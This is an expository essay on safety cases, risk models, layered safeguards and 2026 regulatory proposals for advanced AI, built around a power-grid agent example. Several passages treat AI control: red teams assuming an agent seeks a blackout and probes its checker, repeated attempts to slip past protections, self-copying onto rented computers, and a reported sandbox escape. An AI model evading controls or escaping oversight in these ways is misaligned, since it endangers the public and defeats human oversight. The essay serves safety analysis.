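They also define an AI system as causing a catastrophe if the catastrophe occurs and would have been unlikely without the system's direct involvement. If a storm would have blacked out the country whoever was in charge, the blackout doesn't count against the agent. It is less clear whether the agent causes a blackout if it does nothing during a fault that human operators would have handled, because inaction may not be "direct involvement". The developers would have to settle this in the second step.

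The first step is also harder than it looks. *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (Long, 2026) explains that safety engineers draw a boundary around the parts of the world they are responsible for. If the boundary is too small, nobody deals with some of the risks, and if it is too large, the developers are responsible for things they can't control. For example, the grid's developers might leave a neighbouring country's power stations outside the boundary and state how much power may flow across the border.

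### Arguments for each part

Clymer and colleagues describe four kinds of argument that a system will not cause a particular harm:

- Inability: it could not cause the harm even without restrictions.
- Control: it could not cause the harm with the existing safeguards in place.
- Trustworthiness: it could cause the harm, but it reliably behaves as intended.
- Deference: AI advisers at least as credible as human experts judge that it is safe.

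An inability argument cannot cover the agent's main job, because any agent that operates a country's breakers can black out the country. But it might cover a secondary risk, such as the agent breaking into the computers that set the protective relays. A red team, a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses, could build a replica of those computers and train a copy of the agent on human demonstrations of break-ins. If the copy still failed to break in, the original probably couldn't either. The developers would also have to argue that the red team had thought of roughly the same methods as a real attacker, and that the agent would not learn to break in before the approval expired.

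The main argument would be about control. The formal proof supports it by showing that the checker allows only commands that keep the grid recoverable in the world model. The red team would then assume that the agent wants to cause a blackout and look for the agent's best way around the checker.

Clymer and colleagues list formal certification under trustworthiness, where the proof would be about the AI system's own behaviour. Proving this for a large trained network is much harder than proving something about a small checker. Evidence of trustworthiness is still useful, because an agent that never looks for gaps in the checker is less likely to exploit one. Tests and inspection of the agent's internal activity can both provide such evidence, but neither can rule out a rare failure.

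### What the proof needs from other evidence

Each assumption behind the proof needs its own evidence, and the developers should decide in advance what would count against it.

| Assumption | Evidence for it | Event that should suspend approval |
|---|---|---|
| The wiring matches the records | Site inspections, and a test of each breaker after repairs | A breaker disconnects the wrong line |
| Sensor readings are genuine | Live comparison of neighbouring sensors | Readings conflict by more than the known measurement error |
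| The world model predicts loads correctly | Comparison with measured loads and past faults | A line carries more than the model's maximum |
| Every command passes through the checker | Limits on network access, and attacks by a red team | A command reaches a breaker by another route |
| The installed software is the version in the proof | Cryptographic signatures and a log of updates | Staff find an update that nobody approved |
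| Demand and line failures stay within the stated limits | Weather and demand forecasts | Forecast demand exceeds the limit |

Some of this evidence is close to conclusive. An engineer who opens a breaker and sees the right line go dead knows how that breaker is connected. A red team's failure to get around the checker is weaker evidence, because a better team might have succeeded.

Clymer and colleagues recommend that regulators also review a "risk case", an argument that the system is dangerous. The people who write a safety case have a reason to look for evidence that supports it. A second team with the opposite task might ask when anyone last inspected a circuit breaker that the safety case relies on.

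### Withdrawing and renewing approval

Clymer and colleagues propose that approval last for a fixed period and that extending it require a new assessment. Auditors would also keep checking whether the safety case still holds and revoke the approval if new evidence undermines it.

A harmless incident can justify stopping an agent's operation. Suppose inspectors are 99 per cent sure that the wiring records are well kept. A year's checks have a 0.02 per cent chance of finding a wrongly connected breaker if the records are well kept, and a 20 per cent chance if they are badly kept. The checks find one, and a crew fixes it before it does any harm. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that the records are badly kept rises from 1 per cent to 91 per cent. Other breakers may therefore be wrongly connected too, so the agent should stop operating breakers until crews have checked more of them.

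Developers of general AI models have also paused work after incidents. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an agent escaped a training sandbox.

The grid must keep running, so the safety case needs a plan for operating it without the agent. Human operators may lose their skills if the agent does all the work for years. The government could require them to run the grid themselves for a few days each month, and refuse to renew the agent's approval if they no longer can. Otherwise, it might hesitate to withdraw approval even when it has good reason to.

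### Why a safety case also needs a risk model

Touzet and colleagues argue that a safety case cannot replace a risk model. A safety case is an argument for a conclusion, while a risk model lays out the ways a hazard could lead to harm and estimates how likely and how severe each one is. Without a risk model, developers may defend the system only against the dangers they thought of.

One standard tool is an event tree, which follows an initial event through the steps that lead to harm. Suppose that the chance of somebody forging the grid's sensor readings is 1 per cent a year. The comparison with other sensors misses the forgery one time in ten, the checker then admits a dangerous command half the time, and the relays fail to contain the damage one time in ten. The yearly probability of a blackout by this path is

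0.01 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.00005, or one in 20,000.

But an attacker who can forge readings might also be able to disable the relays. In that case the last factor is 1 instead of 0.1, and the probability rises to one in 2,000, half the total risk the government permits. Touzet and colleagues criticise published estimates of AI risk for overlooking dependencies like this, and point out that most measure only what a model can do. A high score on a hacking test is an input to a risk model, but it doesn't indicate who would use the skill, against what target, or how much damage would follow.

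A proof can remove a branch from the tree. If engineers prove that nobody can change the relay settings over a network, a remote attacker cannot disable the relays this way, and the estimate returns to one in 20,000. Touzet and colleagues want this kind of evidence for the most severe events, as in other dangerous industries. They call for more research on verifiable AI systems because current models are too opaque for anyone to produce it. They suggest that developers build the risk models, independent experts audit them, and regulators compare the results with limits set in advance.

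### How much confidence a safety case deserves

The Singapore Consensus treats formal verification as one research area among many. It groups the field into assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems and controlling systems after deployment, and says that several kinds of protection should support each other. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as "structured, defensible arguments" that a system is acceptably safe in a given context. An argument is defensible only if it can survive informed criticism, so a long list of favourable test results isn't enough.

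Clymer and colleagues rated 16 example arguments by how soon developers could use them, how much confidence they could provide, and how well they would work for very powerful systems. None received full marks on all three. The highest-rated were monitoring, having a model write out its reasoning, and trying safety methods on stand-in systems first.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, proposes that no frontier training run using reinforcement learning (training by reward) continue without structured safety documentation. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they are difficult to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

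Safety engineers usually assess a system under the conditions it was designed for and assume that people use it as intended. Long's more basic concern is that it is unclear how to apply these methods to highly capable AI, or whether they would work, without first solving scientific problems about how agents behave. For example, inspectors can assess a relay as a self-contained device, but an agent with internet access could rent computers elsewhere and run copies of itself on them, so inspectors would have assessed only part of the system. This objection is weaker for a grid agent with no outside connection, though blocking the connection also makes the agent less useful.

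Any argument may also contain a mistake. Suppose a safety case concludes that the yearly risk is 0.01 per cent, well below the limit of 0.1 per cent. Reviewers think there is a 2 per cent chance that the case contains a serious error, and that the risk would be 5 per cent if it does. The overall risk is then

0.98 × 0.01% + 0.02 × 5% ≈ 0.11%,

which is above the limit. Reducing the calculated risk to zero would still leave 0.1 per cent. If a better review cut the chance of a serious error to 0.5 per cent, the overall risk would fall to about 0.035 per cent. Once the calculated risk is small, the developers therefore gain more by having other people attack the argument than by refining the calculation. The figures for error are themselves rough guesses, since nobody has a record of how often safety cases for advanced AI turn out to be wrong.

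### Layers of protection

A common reply to the limits on proof is that no single protection has to be perfect if there are several. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes "defense in depth" from training to deployment. Sandboxes contain models during research. Tests and close monitoring cover internal use, and further safeguards protect against misuse and misaligned behaviour after release.

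Suppose a dangerous command has to get past the checker, the control-room staff and the protective relays, and each fails to stop it 1 per cent of the time. If the failures are independent, only one such command in a million will get past all three.

Now suppose there is also a 0.1 per cent chance that something disables all three at once, such as an attack that forges the readings they all rely on. The total becomes about

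0.001 + 0.000001 = 0.001001,

or roughly one in 1,000, which is a thousand times worse. A fourth layer that relies on the same readings would reduce this total by only about 0.1 per cent. Halving the probability of the shared cause would cut it almost in half.

Testing each layer separately will not reveal a shared cause of failure. Showing directly that all three layers fail together at most once in a million dangerous commands would take about three million such commands. A shared cause with a probability of 0.1 per cent would probably show up within 3,000 joint tests, but only if the tests reproduce it. For example, tests that always use genuine readings would never reveal failures caused by forged readings.

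The case for independence therefore has to come mainly from the design. For example, the relays could have their own sensors and no network connection, and the staff could see readings that do not pass through the agent. Formal proof can be especially useful here, because proving that no command from the agent's network can reach the relays rules out a group of shared causes. Others remain, such as a strong solar storm, which can disturb equipment across an entire country.

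An agent that tries to get past the protections can try more than once. If each attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of success, a million attempts have a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. If the staff suspend the agent the first time they catch it, the chance stays at about one in a million. But to do this they must be able to tell an attack from an ordinary mistake, and if the checker blocks harmless errors every day, they may get used to dismissing its warnings.

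Layers of safeguards can make up for a missing proof when they fail for different reasons and people act on the first warning, but they are a poor substitute when the same hidden flaw could defeat all of them.

### A legal requirement for safety bounds

Max Tegmark proposes making it illegal to build AGI without quantitative safety bounds. Developers would have to show how small the risk is before building it, instead of regulators having to show that it is dangerous. Critics respond that if such bounds are impossible to prove, the rule amounts to a permanent ban.

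If a law demanded a universal guarantee of safety, no useful AI agent for controlling a power grid could meet it, since some conceivable wiring fault would turn one of the agent's commands into a disaster. A law that accepted a bound on risk under stated assumptions would be much less strict. An agent whose commands must pass a checker might qualify, provided that regulators accepted the evidence that the world model is accurate. There is a precedent in aviation, where regulators approve flight software whose required reliability nobody could demonstrate by testing alone, because they also accept evidence about how engineers designed and checked it.

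Even the milder law would probably amount to a ban on general-purpose assistants for now, because nobody has a world model that covers everything users might do with an assistant's answers. But the theorems about computation do not rule out finding an adequate bound for such a system, so the evidence does not support calling the ban permanent.

Some people would welcome a ban. One group expects developers to build superintelligence before they know how to align it, and wants governments to stop them. Another wants AI to remain a tool that people control, and would object to autonomous systems smarter than humans even if they were well behaved. Both groups would see the critics' objection as a point in the rule's favor. But requiring proof is an unreliable way to get a ban, because the ban ends as soon as somebody supplies a proof. If the law didn't specify which harms the bound must cover,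 a developer could prove that a superintelligence will never open breaker 12 and claim to have complied.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and because the benefits of AI would be great. He also believes that AI can be built safely, and writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. His disagreement with supporters of a ban is therefore partly about what evidence should persuade a developer that AI cannot be built safely.

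### What AI companies asked for in late 2026

Amodei's essay, published on 30 November 2026, outlines legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI systems that improve AI, and a slower pace for the whole industry. Amodei writes that "we can never reduce risks to precisely zero," but that good choices can make them very small.

*Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) describes proposed rules that would require companies to assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and to disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test the models for dangers that include cyberattacks and loss of control. The government could block a release, or even internal training and use, if the model posed an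 "unacceptable risk to the public". Evaluators inside each company would have roughly the same access as employees, which could give them evidence that external tests miss.

The speed limit would prevent a much more capable model from immediately helping to build its successor. Reece (2026), in *Today's AI safety posts*, quotes Amodei comparing a legal waiting period of 60 days or more with the 14 days Anthropic has adopted voluntarily. At one test per second, 14 days allow about 1.2 million tests, enough to rule out a failure rate above about 2.5 in a million under the tested conditions. Sixty days would lower that figure to about 0.6 in a million. Companies can run many tests in parallel, so the main benefit of waiting is more time for people to study the model and think of new tests.

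Amodei would also keep existing liability law, so a company that followed the new rules could still be liable for harm caused by a lack of reasonable care. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with this but criticises Amodei's essay for asserting, without much argument, that careful work can make the risks acceptable. The criticism is fair, because a safety case would have to demonstrate the essay's claim that the risks can be very small, and the proposed law sets no figure for how small they must be.

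On the same day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Their reason, which Reece quotes, is that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. To pass each threshold, a developer would have to demonstrate that "sufficient safeguards are in place".

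Constantin notes that the proposal does not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. Until somebody defines "sufficient", a company could approve itself. But the proposal assigns the burden of proof to the developer, and it gives one criterion for the first threshold, which is whether people can still monitor what models do.

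OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. Like other capability scores, perplexity could help determine when a developer needs a new safety case. It could not show that the safeguards work, because two models with the same score may differ greatly in their aims and their access to the world.

None of these proposals asks for proof that a system will never cause a catastrophe. They differ in what happens when the evidence settles nothing:

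| Proposal | Standard of evidence | If the evidence is inconclusive |
|---|---|---|
| Tegmark | A quantitative bound on the risk | Building the system is illegal |
| Amodei | Risk assessments and outside tests, with no finding of unacceptable risk | The model can go ahead unless the government treats the uncertainty itself as unacceptable |
| Altman and Brockman | A demonstration that safeguards are sufficient | The developer may not pass the threshold |

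This difference could matter more than the exact level of permitted risk. Suppose inspectors review 100 models, ten of which are dangerous. They identify five of the dangerous ones and show that 30 others are safe, but reach no conclusion about the remaining 65. A rule that blocks only models proven to be dangerous would allow all 65, including five dangerous ones. A rule that requires evidence of safety would block those five, along with 60 harmless models. Better inspection methods would reduce errors under either rule.
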